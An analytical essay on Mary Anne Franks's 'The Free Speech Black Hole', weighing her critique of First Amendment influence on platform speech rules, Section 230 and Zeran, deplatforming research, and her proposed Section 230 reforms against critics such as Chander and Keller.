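# Mary Anne Franks's "The Free Speech Black Hole" and the argument over special legal treatment for online platforms

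## What the essay says is pulling the internet towards the First Amendment

"The Free Speech Black Hole" is an essay by the American law professor Mary Anne Franks about the influence of US free-speech law on the internet. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 21 August 2019 as paper no. 19-03 in *Free Speech Futures*, a series that asked scholars to think beyond existing First Amendment doctrine. The First Amendment is the part of the US Constitution that forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech. Franks says explicitly that it does not bind private companies such as Facebook or Google, but she fears its influence on the internet. She argues that lawyers, executives, politicians and users apply its ideas where it has no legal force, and that the resulting rules for the internet damage democracy, personal autonomy and the search for truth.

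Franks taught at the University of Miami when she wrote the essay and moved to George Washington University in 2023, according to her 2024 curriculum vitae. Since 2018 she has been president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. In 2013, according to George Washington's law school, she drafted the first model criminal statute against distributing intimate images without consent.

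### Why the First Amendment does not bind platforms

The First Amendment says Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. Courts have extended this limit to government at every level but not to private parties, a distinction lawyers call the state action doctrine. A social media company can therefore close a user's account because of his opinions without violating the amendment, while a city that bars him from a public park for the same reason may violate it. Franks compares the company to a nightclub, which owes its patrons no Second Amendment right to carry guns, and to parents, who owe their children no Fourth Amendment protection against searches.

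One of the doctrine's rare exceptions covers private bodies that perform a function government has traditionally and exclusively performed. Some lawyers have argued that the big platforms fit this exception because they are today's public forums. Two months before the essay appeared, the Supreme Court made that argument very hard to defend in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019).

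The case concerned Manhattan Neighborhood Network, a private nonprofit that ran the borough's public access cable channels. Two producers made a film about the network's alleged neglect of East Harlem. The network aired the film, received complaints and, after a further dispute, suspended both producers from all its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that private parties have always offered places for other people to speak, such as grocery stores with notice boards and comedy clubs with open mic nights. He reasoned that "merely hosting speech by others" does not make the host a state actor, and that if it did, owners would have to accept every speaker or close the forum.

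Franks applies this to social media without further argument, and little is needed. The majority found no state action even though New York City had chosen the network to run the channels and New York State regulated it heavily, and Facebook's ties to government are looser than that. The dissent doesn't much help a platform's users either, because the four dissenters accepted the theory that the network was managing city property.

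In *Halleck*, Kavanaugh also described the Free Speech Clause as restraining governments and protecting private actors, so a platform has First Amendment rights of its own. Franks writes that companies are exercising those rights when they ban users or delete posts. Her complaint about the amendment's influence therefore relies in part on the protection it gives platforms.

### Section 230 and the bookseller

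The Constitution allows a company to take posts down, but ordinary liability law determines whether someone can sue it over the posts it leaves up.

Suppose a book contains a false and damaging claim about a surgeon. The publisher is liable for the claim even if nobody there noticed it. A bookseller who stocks thousands of titles cannot read them all, so under a rule called distributor liability, she is liable only once she knows, or should know, about the libel. If the surgeon writes to her, points to the page and asks her to stop selling the book, and she doesn't, he can sue her too.

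Early online services did not know which of the two roles a court would give them. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened messages on its bulletin boards and advertised that it did. The ruling gave other services a reason to leave bad material alone.

Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under the heading "Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material". Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service also owes no damages for restricting, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". Congress thus expected private companies to delete speech that the government could not restrict. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal, intellectual property or communications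 privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims.

The hosting protection mentions publishers but not distributors, which left room for Kenneth Zeran to argue that distributors could still be liable. On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, an unknown person posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran alerted AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but new ones followed. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL as the surgeon might sue the bookseller, arguing that the company had been notified and had been too slow to act.

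In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected the claim. He reasoned that in defamation law everyone who passes on a statement publishes it. A distributor is a publisher judged by a more lenient standard, so the word "publisher" in the statute covers both. He added that a service with millions of users could not investigate every complaint, and its safest course would be to delete whatever anyone objected to, defamatory or not. Anyone who disliked a post could exploit this just by complaining. A service that looked for bad material would also know about more of it, and so face more liability. The California Supreme Court, in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, called *Zeran* the leading case on Section 230 immunity, and an Open Casebook text on internet law describes virtually every later case as following it.

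So the bookseller who ignores the surgeon's letter can lose in court, while a website that ignores the same letter generally cannot. This difference is an example of platform exceptionalism, the exemption of online platforms from legal duties that bind other businesses, or the belief that they deserve it. "Internet exceptionalism" is an older and broader phrase. InformIT's *The Third Wave of Internet Exceptionalism* treats Section 230 as a leading example. Franks uses neither phrase in "The Free Speech Black Hole". She mentions the statute there in a single sentence, as a "generous immunity" that gives companies room to experiment, and saves her criticism of it for other work, such as *The Internet as a Speech Machine and Other Myths Confounding Section 230* (Citron and Franks, 2020).

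### A legal mistake and a policy belief

Franks begins with public opinion. The Freedom Forum Institute's *The State of the First Amendment* (2019) is based on telephone interviews with 1,007 American adults in May and June of that year. Sixty-five percent of them, including 71 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats, agreed that social media companies "violate users' First Amendment rights" when they ban people for the content of their posts. That view is legally wrong, and Franks takes the figure as a sign of the amendment's grip on the public imagination.

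One detail of the survey supports her argument even better, though she does not use it. Respondents who could name at least three of the five First Amendment freedoms agreed more often (71 percent) than those who could name fewer (64 percent). Knowing more about the amendment apparently did not help people understand its limits. But the gap is small and the better-informed group must have been a minority, so this is weak evidence.

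The wording is a larger problem, because some of the people who agreed may have meant that a court would find a violation, and others only that such bans offend the spirit of free speech. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has asked a question closer to the law, which is whether the First Amendment means that Facebook must let all Americans express themselves freely on its pages. In 2021, 61 percent wrongly thought so, according to The Week's *Most Americans incorrectly believe Facebook activity is protected by First Amendment*, and in 2022, 51 percent did, according to The Bradford Era's *Civics schooling sorely lacking* (2022). Annenberg's question differed from the 2019 survey's, so its figures do not form a trend with that survey's 65 percent, but they do confirm that the mistake was common.

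Franks separates this mistake from a belief about policy. Many people who know that the First Amendment does not bind Facebook still think Facebook should follow the amendment's principles. Civil libertarians commonly hold this view, she writes, and the technology companies have endorsed it. This view matters more to her argument than the legal error does, because a judge can correct an error of law but has no grounds to correct a company that chooses to model its rules on the First Amendment.

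Later polling suggests that the legal mistake and the policy belief are harder to separate than this. Goldberg (2026), in *Free Speech Online*, analysed a 2021 Knight Foundation survey with four questions about how the amendment applies to private companies and individuals. People who answered more of them correctly were less supportive of extending constitutional free-speech protections to social media, even after adjustment for education, age, party and other traits. Perhaps some of the policy belief rests on the legal mistake and would fade with it, or perhaps people who like the idea assume it is already the law. The correlation is not enough to tell which. Many people still hold the belief; in a 2025 YouGov survey that Goldberg reports, 48 percent agreed that the internet should be an uncensored "free-speech zone" and 29 percent disagreed. But 65 percent in the same year accepted that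 free speech does not oblige companies to amplify everyone's views. People seem more willing to support the principle in the abstract than when it imposes duties on companies.

### Where the pull comes from

Franks cites an earlier use of the gravity metaphor by Rebecca Tushnet, who wrote in 2004 that First Amendment values had exerted a gravitational pull on fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying. Franks's main authority is the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote of the amendment's "cultural magnetism" in *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004). He argued that the side that can claim free speech in an American dispute often believes, and often correctly, that it has the upper hand, while its opponents fear looking like enemies of freedom. People with other kinds of grievance therefore have a reason to present them as free-speech claims. Schauer suspected that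 the press strengthens the effect, since journalists have a direct stake in free speech that they lack in other constitutional values. Franks extends the point to search engines and social networks, which she expects to be even more invested in free-speech rhetoric than the older media were.

Schauer's account is less sweeping than the image of a black hole suggests. He also tried to explain why a great deal of speech never attracts the First Amendment, and he attributed this to an "often serendipitous" mixture of political, cultural, social and economic factors. On that view, the magnetism is strong in some places and absent in others. This doesn't necessarily undermine Franks's argument, because if culture and economics produced the pull, they can presumably weaken it. Franks ends her essay hoping that they will.

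Franks draws on Kate Klonick's 2018 study of how YouTube, Facebook and Twitter developed their rules. She quotes Klonick's finding that lawyers "trained and acculturated in American free speech norms" oversaw the work. The lawyers may not have copied First Amendment doctrine directly, but their background directly affected how the policies were structured. This is the most concrete part of Franks's diagnosis because it identifies the people who brought American norms into the platforms' rules. Those rules also applied to users in countries such as Brazil and Germany, though no American court had required the platforms to adopt them.

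Another influence, older than any of these companies, is John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He declared in 1996 that cyberspace consists of "transactions, relationships, and thought itself" and is not where bodies live. Franks used his phrase in the title of a 2019 book chapter, "Not Where Bodies Live". Her objection concerns the line between speech and conduct, on which much of First Amendment law depends. Once people imagine the internet as pure speech, every argument about behaviour online becomes an argument about free expression. Following a woman home every night is conduct, but on Barlow's view sending her three hundred messages is only speech, so any rule against it starts to look like censorship.

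Franks also points to the companies' self-interest. She quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson on the mood of Silicon Valley around 2012, when a Twitter executive called the company the "free speech wing of the free speech party". She argues that companies used such language for years to justify doing little about terrorist training videos or "revenge porn", and to pass off their passivity as principled neutrality.

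This last explanation differs from the others. Klonick's lawyers appear to have believed in what they were doing, whereas a company that talks about liberty because moderation is expensive is using the First Amendment as a respectable excuse. Franks does not estimate how much of the industry's conduct came from conviction and how much from convenience. The answer affects the remedy, because argument might persuade an executive who holds a mistaken theory of free speech but is less likely to persuade one whose theory also saves money.

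The pull can also affect judges, and *Zeran*, which Franks does not discuss in the essay, is a likely example. Wilkinson was interpreting a statute about private lawsuits, and no one had asked him whether the Constitution protected the T-shirt hoax. But he based much of his reasoning on the "chilling effect" that liability would have on speech, a phrase that lawyers associate with the First Amendment. His concern for speech had some basis in the statute, in which Congress praised the internet's "true diversity of political discourse."

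### The expansionist view

Schauer also described a constant outward pressure on the amendment's boundaries. Franks sees that pressure in what she calls the expansionist view, which holds that large private platforms should have First Amendment obligations. Its supporters, who include civil libertarians, politicians and scholars, argue that Facebook, Twitter and Google have become "statelike" and in some ways influence speech more than the government does. If the amendment is meant to stop a powerful body from deciding who may speak, it seems odd to exempt the most powerful ones. Franks concedes much of this, calling the companies' influence terrifying and saying there are very good reasons to be nervous about it.

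In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, her comment on the ruling of that name, Lakier mentions critics who use "First Amendment expansionism" differently from Franks, to mean the Supreme Court's habit of protecting advertising and corporate speech that earlier courts left alone. Franks also uses the term loosely. She defines it as a view about obligations, but later applies "expansionist" to critics who complain that a ban violates "the principle if not the law" of free speech. Those critics need not want any obligation, since a person can think Twitter was unwise to ban someone and still be glad that no court can reverse the decision.

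Franks challenges the premise of the expansionists, who want platforms to have a legal duty to follow the First Amendment. She argues that they take for granted that a doctrine from late eighteenth-century America, with two centuries of interpretation, is the best available basis for governing global communications. Franks thinks the First Amendment has failed democracy, autonomy and truth even in the United States. She could have made a purely practical case instead, since a platform under the same restraints as a city government would have to carry a great deal of lawful abuse that it now deletes.

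## Whether the First Amendment is a good model for speech online

Lawyers usually defend free speech as a means to other ends. They say it helps citizens govern themselves, lets people develop and express their personalities, and brings out the truth. Franks accepts these aims, which she calls democracy, autonomy and truth, but argues in her Knight First Amendment Institute essay that First Amendment doctrine works against all three.

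Much of the argument first appeared in Franks's 2018 law review article *Fearless Speech*, and she has developed it in two books. *The Cult of the Constitution* (2019) describes devotees of free speech and of gun rights as members of a cult. The second book, also titled *Fearless Speech* (2024), argues that the First Amendment has done little for the bravest speakers in American history. Few critics have responded to "The Free Speech Black Hole" on its own.

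### Democracy and who uses the right

The men who wrote the First Amendment excluded women and people of colour, and white men have interpreted it for most of the years since. No woman sat on the Supreme Court until 1981. To find out who brings free-speech cases, Franks searched the legal database Westlaw in September 2018 for Supreme Court decisions containing "First Amendment" and "free speech". She counted 515 cases about freedom of expression, found that women had brought 59 of them, and concluded that men had brought the other 89 percent.

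That conclusion can't be right as it stands, because newspapers, unions and state governments bring cases too. Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech and the First Amendment*, classified 423 Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly since 1946, and more than a third of them had no individual on either side. The small number of women is still striking, but it needs to be compared with other areas of law. If women also brought about 11 percent of the Court's tax or property cases, the figure would reflect the American legal system in general and have little to do with free speech.

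Franks also uses Coates to support a claim about wealth, quoting his finding that almost half of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses and trade groups. His Supreme Court figures are a little lower. Businesses took part in 26 percent of the cases before 1976 and 34 percent afterwards, and their share has mostly stayed between 35 and 40 percent since the late 1980s. Their success rate rose from 20 percent before 1976 to 55 percent afterwards, the same as the rate for individuals.

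This count includes newspapers and film companies, and some of their victories protected people with little power. Coates classes *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as a business case, although the newspaper was defending an advertisement that supported the civil rights movement. More tellingly, he found that until 1976 the only companies that had persuaded the Court to strike down a law on free-speech grounds were those in the business of expression. That year the Court overturned a ban on advertising drug prices in *Virginia Pharmacy*, and other companies began to challenge ordinary regulation. By 2014, a meat industry group was objecting to country-of-origin labels in the federal appeals courts, and funeral companies were objecting to limits on their trade names.

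This does not by itself show that the doctrine is a bad one. Voting was also once reserved for white men, and the remedy was to extend it to others. The founders also have less to do with modern free-speech law than Franks suggests, since the Supreme Court did not use the First Amendment to strike down a law until 1931. According to Coates, the landmark cases that gave the amendment its modern prominence mostly concerned dissidents, public employees, students and civil rights activists. He blames the shift toward protecting corporations on a few decisions between 1976 and 1980, which courts could reverse without abandoning the rest. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) proposes dismantling the precedents behind corporate speech rights so that the amendment again serves human speakers and listeners. Franks could reply that the judges who built the modern doctrine were as unrepresentative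 as the founders. Every Supreme Court justice was a white man until 1967, though the Court protected civil rights activists in those years.

Franks takes a better argument from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who pointed out that the First Amendment stops the government from taking speech away but gives none to people who lack it. A promise that the state won't seize printing presses does little for someone who can't afford one. This argument would hold even if half of all the justices had been women.

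The internet has weakened that argument because publishing online costs almost nothing. Kathrine Gutierrez makes a progressive case for cheap speech in *Keeping Speech Cheap*, a reply to the law professor Louis Michael Seidman, not Franks. Seidman had argued that free speech favours whoever owns the most property, and that cheap online speech doesn't change this because sorting through it takes capital. Gutierrez replies that volunteers can do the sorting. #MeToo and Black Lives Matter spread through hashtags, without a newspaper or a television station. She adds that posting is safer than marching for people who have reason to fear tear gas or arrest, though she concedes that cheap speech probably makes coordinated harassment easier.

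But Gutierrez's examples don't show that the First Amendment is a good model for speech online. One is a Reddit forum about the failings of capitalism, with 413,000 members and a strict ban on "capitalist apologia". The First Amendment would bar a city government from running a public forum that way. Gutierrez credits cheap speech to regulation, namely Section 230 and the net neutrality rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some content. She doesn't claim that the modern free-speech right is itself useful to progressives. Her argument is therefore a stronger objection to Franks's criticism of Section 230 in other work than to this essay.

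### Autonomy and speech that has no answer

Lawyers usually use the term "chilling effect" for people keeping quiet because they fear the law. Franks argues that people also keep quiet because they fear each other. A woman who expects threats may be as likely to stop posting as one who expects a lawsuit. If so, a rule against threats could result in more people speaking.

Her main evidence comes from *Online Harassment, Digital Abuse, and Cyberstalking in America* (Lenhart, Ybarra and colleagues, 2016), a report from the research institute Data & Society. The researchers interviewed 3,002 American internet users aged 15 and over by telephone. Forty-seven percent had experienced at least one of 20 kinds of harassment or abuse, and 27 percent had at some point decided not to post something for fear of harassment. Among people under 30, 41 percent of women and 33 percent of men had held back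 for this reason.

The 47 percent figure is broad because it includes name-calling and hacked accounts. Only 22 percent of users had both experienced such behaviour and called it harassment or abuse. The difference between the sexes is also small outside the younger group. Across all ages, 29 percent of women and 26 percent of men had censored themselves. Franks doesn't cite a much larger gap, between lesbian, gay and bisexual users (57 percent) and heterosexual users (26 percent). The report contradicts itself on race. Its text describes Black users as more likely than white users to hold back, but its table gives 23 percent for Black users and 28 percent for white users. Franks's point about how abuse feels has better support. Among people who had suffered abuse, 32 percent of women and 11 percent of men said it had scared them.

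People who had witnessed harassment were over three times as likely to censor themselves as people who had not, but Lenhart and colleagues did not know which came first. Their figures also do not distinguish between someone who decided against posting an insult and someone who gave up on discussing politics. The survey still supports Franks's claim that fear of other users silences many people. It cannot support the stronger claim in her 2018 article, that harassment chills women and minorities more than "any governmental action", because it did not measure the effect of government action.

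Research on harassment laws comes closer to her point. Penney (2017), in *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online*, gave more than 1,200 people hypothetical scenarios, including a law against cyberbullying and surveillance by governments or companies, and compared their responses. Franks quotes his suggestion that laws against online harassment "may actually facilitate and encourage more speech" from women. But the respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and people who expect to feel safer may not post more. Overall, the survey also supported the conventional worry that regulation deters lawful speech, though some measures deterred it more than others.

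In *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, Citron and Penney (2019) reported another study, in which a cyberharassment law had "salutary effects" on women's online expression. Penney, writing for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, puts the sample at nearly 1,300 American adults. This study also concerned what people would be willing to say or do, and both studies are about laws, while Franks's essay is about company policy. In *Freedom From Speech*, Franks (2022) herself lists stalking, harassment and true threats among the kinds of speech that American law already restricts. The First Amendment therefore leaves room for at least some of the laws that may free women to speak.

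Franks's other argument about autonomy doesn't depend on a survey. The standard American remedy for bad speech is counterspeech, which means answering it with more speech. She points out that every word a woman uses to reply to an attack is one she can't use on a subject of her own. Counterspeech also can't remedy some kinds of speech. If a man publishes nude photographs of his former girlfriend, she has nothing to correct, because the photographs are real, and a reply may only draw more people to them. Publishing someone's home address or immigration status does the same kind of harm.

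Franks calls this unanswerable speech. She notes that Louis Brandeis, the justice most associated with counterspeech, argued in 1890 for a right to keep true but intimate facts out of public view. In the 2018 article, she also counts stalking, propaganda for extermination and "deep fakes" as unanswerable speech.

This is a very good argument against making "more speech" a platform's general policy, but a weaker one against the First Amendment, which has never required the law to rely on counterspeech alone. In *Mary Anne Franks wrongly criticizes First Amendment as irrelevant to courageous speech*, a review of Franks's 2024 book, Vile (2025) observes that most of the doxing, slander and intimidation she describes is already illegal. He grants that she raises fair questions about *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court required proof about a stalker's state of mind before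 a conviction. The doctrine does sometimes make it harder to protect victims, but that is a dispute about where the First Amendment's protection should end.

### Truth and the time to correct a lie

In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Brandeis defended counterspeech as the remedy for falsehood, but only "if there be time" to expose it through discussion. Franks thinks the internet has removed that time. A false story can spread widely before anyone checks it, and a correction may come too late to change first impressions or undo the harm.

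She also claims that corrections can backfire. She cites the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after encountering it repeatedly, and reasons that a correction may strengthen belief in a falsehood by repeating it. But the headline studies she mentions concern people who see the same false headline again, not people who see a false headline and then a correction.

Research on corrections has not supported her claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that backfired. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the wider literature in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), including work on the familiarity mechanism that Franks describes, and concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon. Corrections generally seem worth making, provided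 people see them. These findings do not undermine Franks's argument about time, since a correction that arrives a week late does nothing for people who have already acted on the lie.

Franks also relies on the legal scholar Robert Post for her argument about truth. Post argues that standard First Amendment doctrine is unsuited to creating knowledge. Under that doctrine, there is no such thing as a false idea, whereas researchers make progress by rejecting false ideas. A physics journal that had to treat every submission equally would be useless. But a private journal, like a private platform, can already reject whatever it likes. Its editors also judge a narrow field with expert help, while Facebook's moderators would have to judge everything from vaccines to local gossip. Post gives a good reason to reject neutrality in institutions that produce knowledge, but Franks doesn't show that a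 social network is one of them.

### Who would decide

Anyone who wants to restrict more speech has to say who will restrict it. Franks quotes a well-known form of this objection from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which in the 1970s defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, a town with thousands of Holocaust survivors. The ACLU argues that once the government has the power to violate one person's rights, "it can use ...".

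Franks responds at length to the ACLU's explanation of its choice of clients. She says the ACLU confuses being disliked with being vulnerable, and she rejects the idea that a law against neo-Nazis could as easily be used against a civil rights leader. She writes that a call to exterminate Jews is dangerous, while a message of racial equality is not, no matter how much it offends bigots.

Franks is right about the two messages, but the ACLU worries about the official who has to tell them apart. One of her own examples shows the difficulty. In May 1838 abolitionists, among them women and black men, gathered at Pennsylvania Hall in Philadelphia, and a mob burned the hall down. A newspaper defended the mob by saying that racial mixing tended "to throw society into confusion". Some respectable people in Philadelphia evidently thought racial equality was dangerous, and a city with the power to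 ban dangerous speech might well have banned the convention. Franks draws a different lesson, which is also fair. Because the mayor refused to step in, the abolitionists' right against the government did not protect them from the mob.

Vile makes the same objection to the 2024 book. He writes that Franks seems untroubled that the powerful people she despises would probably choose whom to censor. His review appeared two days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Franks's own article makes the objection harder to dismiss, since she wrote there that racist and sexist speech had helped Trump win in 2016 and that his party controlled every branch of the federal government, which would have enforced any new limits.

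Vile's example of E. Jean Carroll is weaker. He cites her defamation victories over Trump as a case of the weak using First Amendment doctrine against the strong, but she won by getting a court to penalise speech, which is closer to Franks's view than to his. His argument about *Sullivan* is stronger. Franks complains that the ruling in effect created a right to defame public officials negligently. Vile points out that it protected civil rights leaders, as well as the newspaper, from liability for minor factual errors.

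In *Freedom From Speech*, Franks proposes that the law should free people only from speech that seriously threatens truth, autonomy or democracy. This limit works fairly well for autonomy, because a court can hear from a stalker's victim, for example. Threats to truth and democracy are much vaguer, and politicians routinely accuse their opponents of threatening both.

How much the objection matters depends on which of her works it addresses. In the 2018 article, she wants both state and private actors to give the most protection to "fearless" speech, meaning sincere criticism of the powerful at some risk to the speaker, and less to reckless speech. Judges and officials would have to assess speakers' courage. In the essay, she asks only that private companies use a freedom they already have, so officials gain no power. The people who run Facebook, Google and Twitter would make the decisions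 instead, and voters cannot remove them.

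## Whether platforms shielded by Section 230 can be trusted to do better

Franks's remedy requires no new law. In her Knight First Amendment Institute essay, she argues that Facebook, Google and Twitter can use their own speech rights and Section 230's protection to try rules that a government could not constitutionally adopt. They can promote people who have historically had small audiences, make violent or false posts less visible, or ban speakers for their views. Franks calls these efforts "natural experiments" and finds the first results encouraging.

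### What happened after the bans

In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, closed two of its most hateful ones. One mocked overweight people and the other was devoted to racist abuse. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), the study Franks mainly relies on, Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested a common objection to such bans, that the members will take their abuse to other forums. Using more than 100 million posts and comments, they compiled lists of hateful words typical of the two forums, then compared the forums' members with similar users elsewhere on Reddit. After the ban, more members than expected stopped using the site. Those who stayed used the hateful words at least 80 percent less, and the forums they moved to did not become significantly more hateful.

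Given the comparison group, a general change in how people wrote on Reddit is unlikely to explain such a large fall. But word lists can miss new insults, and the researchers did not follow the people who left. Franks writes that platforms' efforts have reduced hateful speech and also "fostered more speech by more diverse groups". The Reddit study supports the first claim, but the researchers did not test the second, which matters more to her argument about autonomy.

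*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, as they moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became much less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but the Trump supporters who moved also showed signs of becoming more toxic and more radical. A ban may therefore leave a smaller but worse group. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the main danger is the size of the audience or the anger of the most committed members.

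Franks's other main example is Alex Jones, the radio host who claimed that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting never took place. YouTube, Facebook, Apple and Spotify all removed some of his material in the summer of 2018, and Twitter permanently suspended him on 6 September. Franks says his influence has waned since then. She cites a New York Times article, published two days before Twitter acted, which reported that his audience had roughly halved in the three weeks after the August bans. Three weeks is a short period, but later research supports her. Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, examined 49 million tweets that were either about Jones and two other banned figures or written by their supporters. Conversation about all three men declined after the bans, and their supporters became less active and less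 toxic.

### The case against immunity

In the essay, Franks treats Section 230 as an opportunity for platforms. In a 2020 article, she and the law professor Danielle Citron blame it for much of the abuse online. Abusive posts attract attention, which platforms sell to advertisers, while the victims suffer the harm. Economists call this a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else suffers the consequences.

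Citron and Franks argue that courts have extended Section 230 far beyond its text and purpose. One of their examples is Armslist, a website that matches gun sellers with buyers. Radcliffe Haughton could not legally buy a gun because his estranged wife, Zina, had a restraining order against him, but he found a seller on Armslist who did not require a background check. In October 2012 he murdered Zina and two of her co-workers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the statute protected Armslist from liability.

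They trace such results to treating everything online as speech. That assumption made some sense in 1996, when the internet was mostly text. People now use it to rent homes and buy weapons, and a gun sale does not become speech just because the buyer and seller met on a website. Courts that assume everything online is speech never ask whether the First Amendment covers the activity.

One amendment that Citron and Franks propose would replace the word "information" in the statute's hosting protection with "speech". A platform would then have to show that the material was speech before it could use the protection. This would work well for gun sales. But Citron and Franks also want platforms to show that the speech is protected by the First Amendment, which causes trouble in defamation cases. The First Amendment generally doesn't protect defamation, so a platform would have to win much of the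 argument over a post before it could use a defence meant to spare it that argument. The change would also give First Amendment doctrine a larger role in private lawsuits, which is odd given that Franks wrote "The Free Speech Black Hole".

They also propose several ways to exclude "Bad Samaritans". Congress could withdraw protection from services that deliberately leave up clearly unlawful and seriously harmful content, from those that solicit or induce unlawful content, or from those that are deliberately indifferent to it. A broader proposal, which Citron developed with Benjamin Wittes, would protect only services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses that clearly cause serious harm. Courts would judge a company's practices as a whole, so it would not lose protection over one slow response. The law professor Eric Goldman objects that companies could not predict what a court would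 find reasonable, and that proving they had acted reasonably would be slow and expensive.

Franks (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, gave a Senate subcommittee exact wording for her own version. A platform would lose protection if it "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from" the speech, or shows "deliberate indifference to harm caused by that speech". This wording is broad. A platform funded by advertising makes money from nearly everything its users post, so the revenue clause alone could remove most of the protection. The indifference clause covers "harm", while the 2020 version covered unlawful content or conduct.

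Franks replies that losing immunity does not make a company liable. A bystander who ignores a robbery gets no protection from a Good Samaritan law, but he isn't guilty of the robbery. Someone suing a platform would still need a valid legal claim, and being offended is not one. This addresses the fear that platforms would be responsible for everything their users write, but not the fear that they would have to pay lawyers to defeat weak claims.

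At the time, Franks hoped the Supreme Court would narrow Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a pending case about YouTube's alleged promotion of terrorist videos. The Court decided the case without ruling on the statute. Franks (2024) then proposed the same two amendments to a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*. She criticised "Section 230 exceptionalism", a narrower version of what people in this debate call platform exceptionalism, and argued that Congress had never meant to abolish distributor liability.

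### Freedom to remove and immunity for hosting

The essay and the testimony can be reconciled, because Franks wants to keep Section 230's protection for removing posts and narrow its protection for leaving them up. Booksellers are in a similar position, since they may refuse to stock any book but are liable if they knowingly sell a libellous one. In 2023 Franks also warned that some proposals to reform Section 230 were attacks on free speech, because they would force platforms to carry speech they wanted to remove.

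In practice the two freedoms are harder to separate, because a platform that experiments will leave some bad material up. Reddit sometimes "quarantines" a forum by adding a warning and removing advertisements, a tactic Franks praises in the essay. A quarantine also proves that Reddit knew about the forum and kept it, so a cautious lawyer might advise Reddit to delete the forum or to avoid finding out about such forums. Citron and Franks make the same criticism of the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, which they say led some platforms to filter everything about sex and others to avoid learning what they hosted. Their own proposal reduces this problem because deliberate indifference is harder to prove than knowledge, but a company would still have to guess how much action was enough.

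Franks has a strong argument for taking that risk, because a company that writes its own rules can also make secret exceptions to them. The essay praises Facebook for banning nonconsensual intimate images in March 2015. In her oral statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Accountability* (2023), she described how Facebook failed to enforce the ban four years later. A famous footballer posted nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape. Facebook's rules required moderators to remove the pictures immediately and delete his account, but a secret programme called cross-check gave celebrities special treatment and blocked the moderators for more than 24 hours. Users reposted the material 6,000 times, and 56 million people saw it. The public learned about the programme only through whistleblowers and journalists.

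### Accusers and false complaints

The law professor Anupam Chander replied to *The Cult of the Constitution* in October 2019. He agreed with Franks that platforms aren't neutral and that they should act against harassment and white supremacy, but he disagreed with the book's proposal to restore distributor liability for social media. Like the court in *Zeran*, he expected that platforms under that rule would delete posts that drew complaints, including posts by marginalised people. He asked whether platforms would have left up the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein after hearing from his lawyers. He thought #MeToo depended on the protection that Franks wants to remove.

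This is the best objection to her proposals. It applies most directly to the book, since a single complaint would not prove deliberate indifference. But a platform that receives a detailed denial from Weinstein's lawyers can't tell who is lying. Leaving the accusation up might lead to a lawsuit, while deleting it costs almost nothing. In her testimony, Franks points out that newspapers and broadcasters face defamation suits and still publish controversial material, but that doesn't help women whose accusations no newspaper has investigated.

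Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, offered evidence for Chander's prediction at a Senate hearing in March 2026. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), she said that platforms receive huge numbers of false complaints under American copyright law and the European Union's Digital Services Act. Governments make such complaints, companies make them against competitors, and platforms have strong incentives to comply. Keller also mentioned Veoh, a video site that won a lawsuit similar to one against YouTube but went bankrupt in the process. Veoh's case shows how much litigation can cost a small company, but it does not show what Section 230 prevents, because the case concerned copyright, which the statute does not cover.

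Chander also doubted that platforms profit from hate. Controversy may hold some users' attention, but hateful material drives others away, and a company that wants a broad audience has reason to remove it. Advertisers sometimes push for removal too. Citron and Franks note that Facebook changed its position on pages promoting rape after 15 companies threatened to withdraw their advertising. But a woman who stays on Facebook and stops posting about politics still sees the advertisements, so the silence that concerns Franks may cost the company little revenue.

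Keller also pointed out that much hate speech and misinformation is lawful, and that Congress could not order platforms to remove it even if it repealed Section 230. Franks's amendments could help a woman whose former boyfriend publishes her nude photographs, provided the law gives her a claim, but they could do little about racist opinions or most false news stories. Franks wants platforms to restrict those too, and she still has to rely on the companies to do it.

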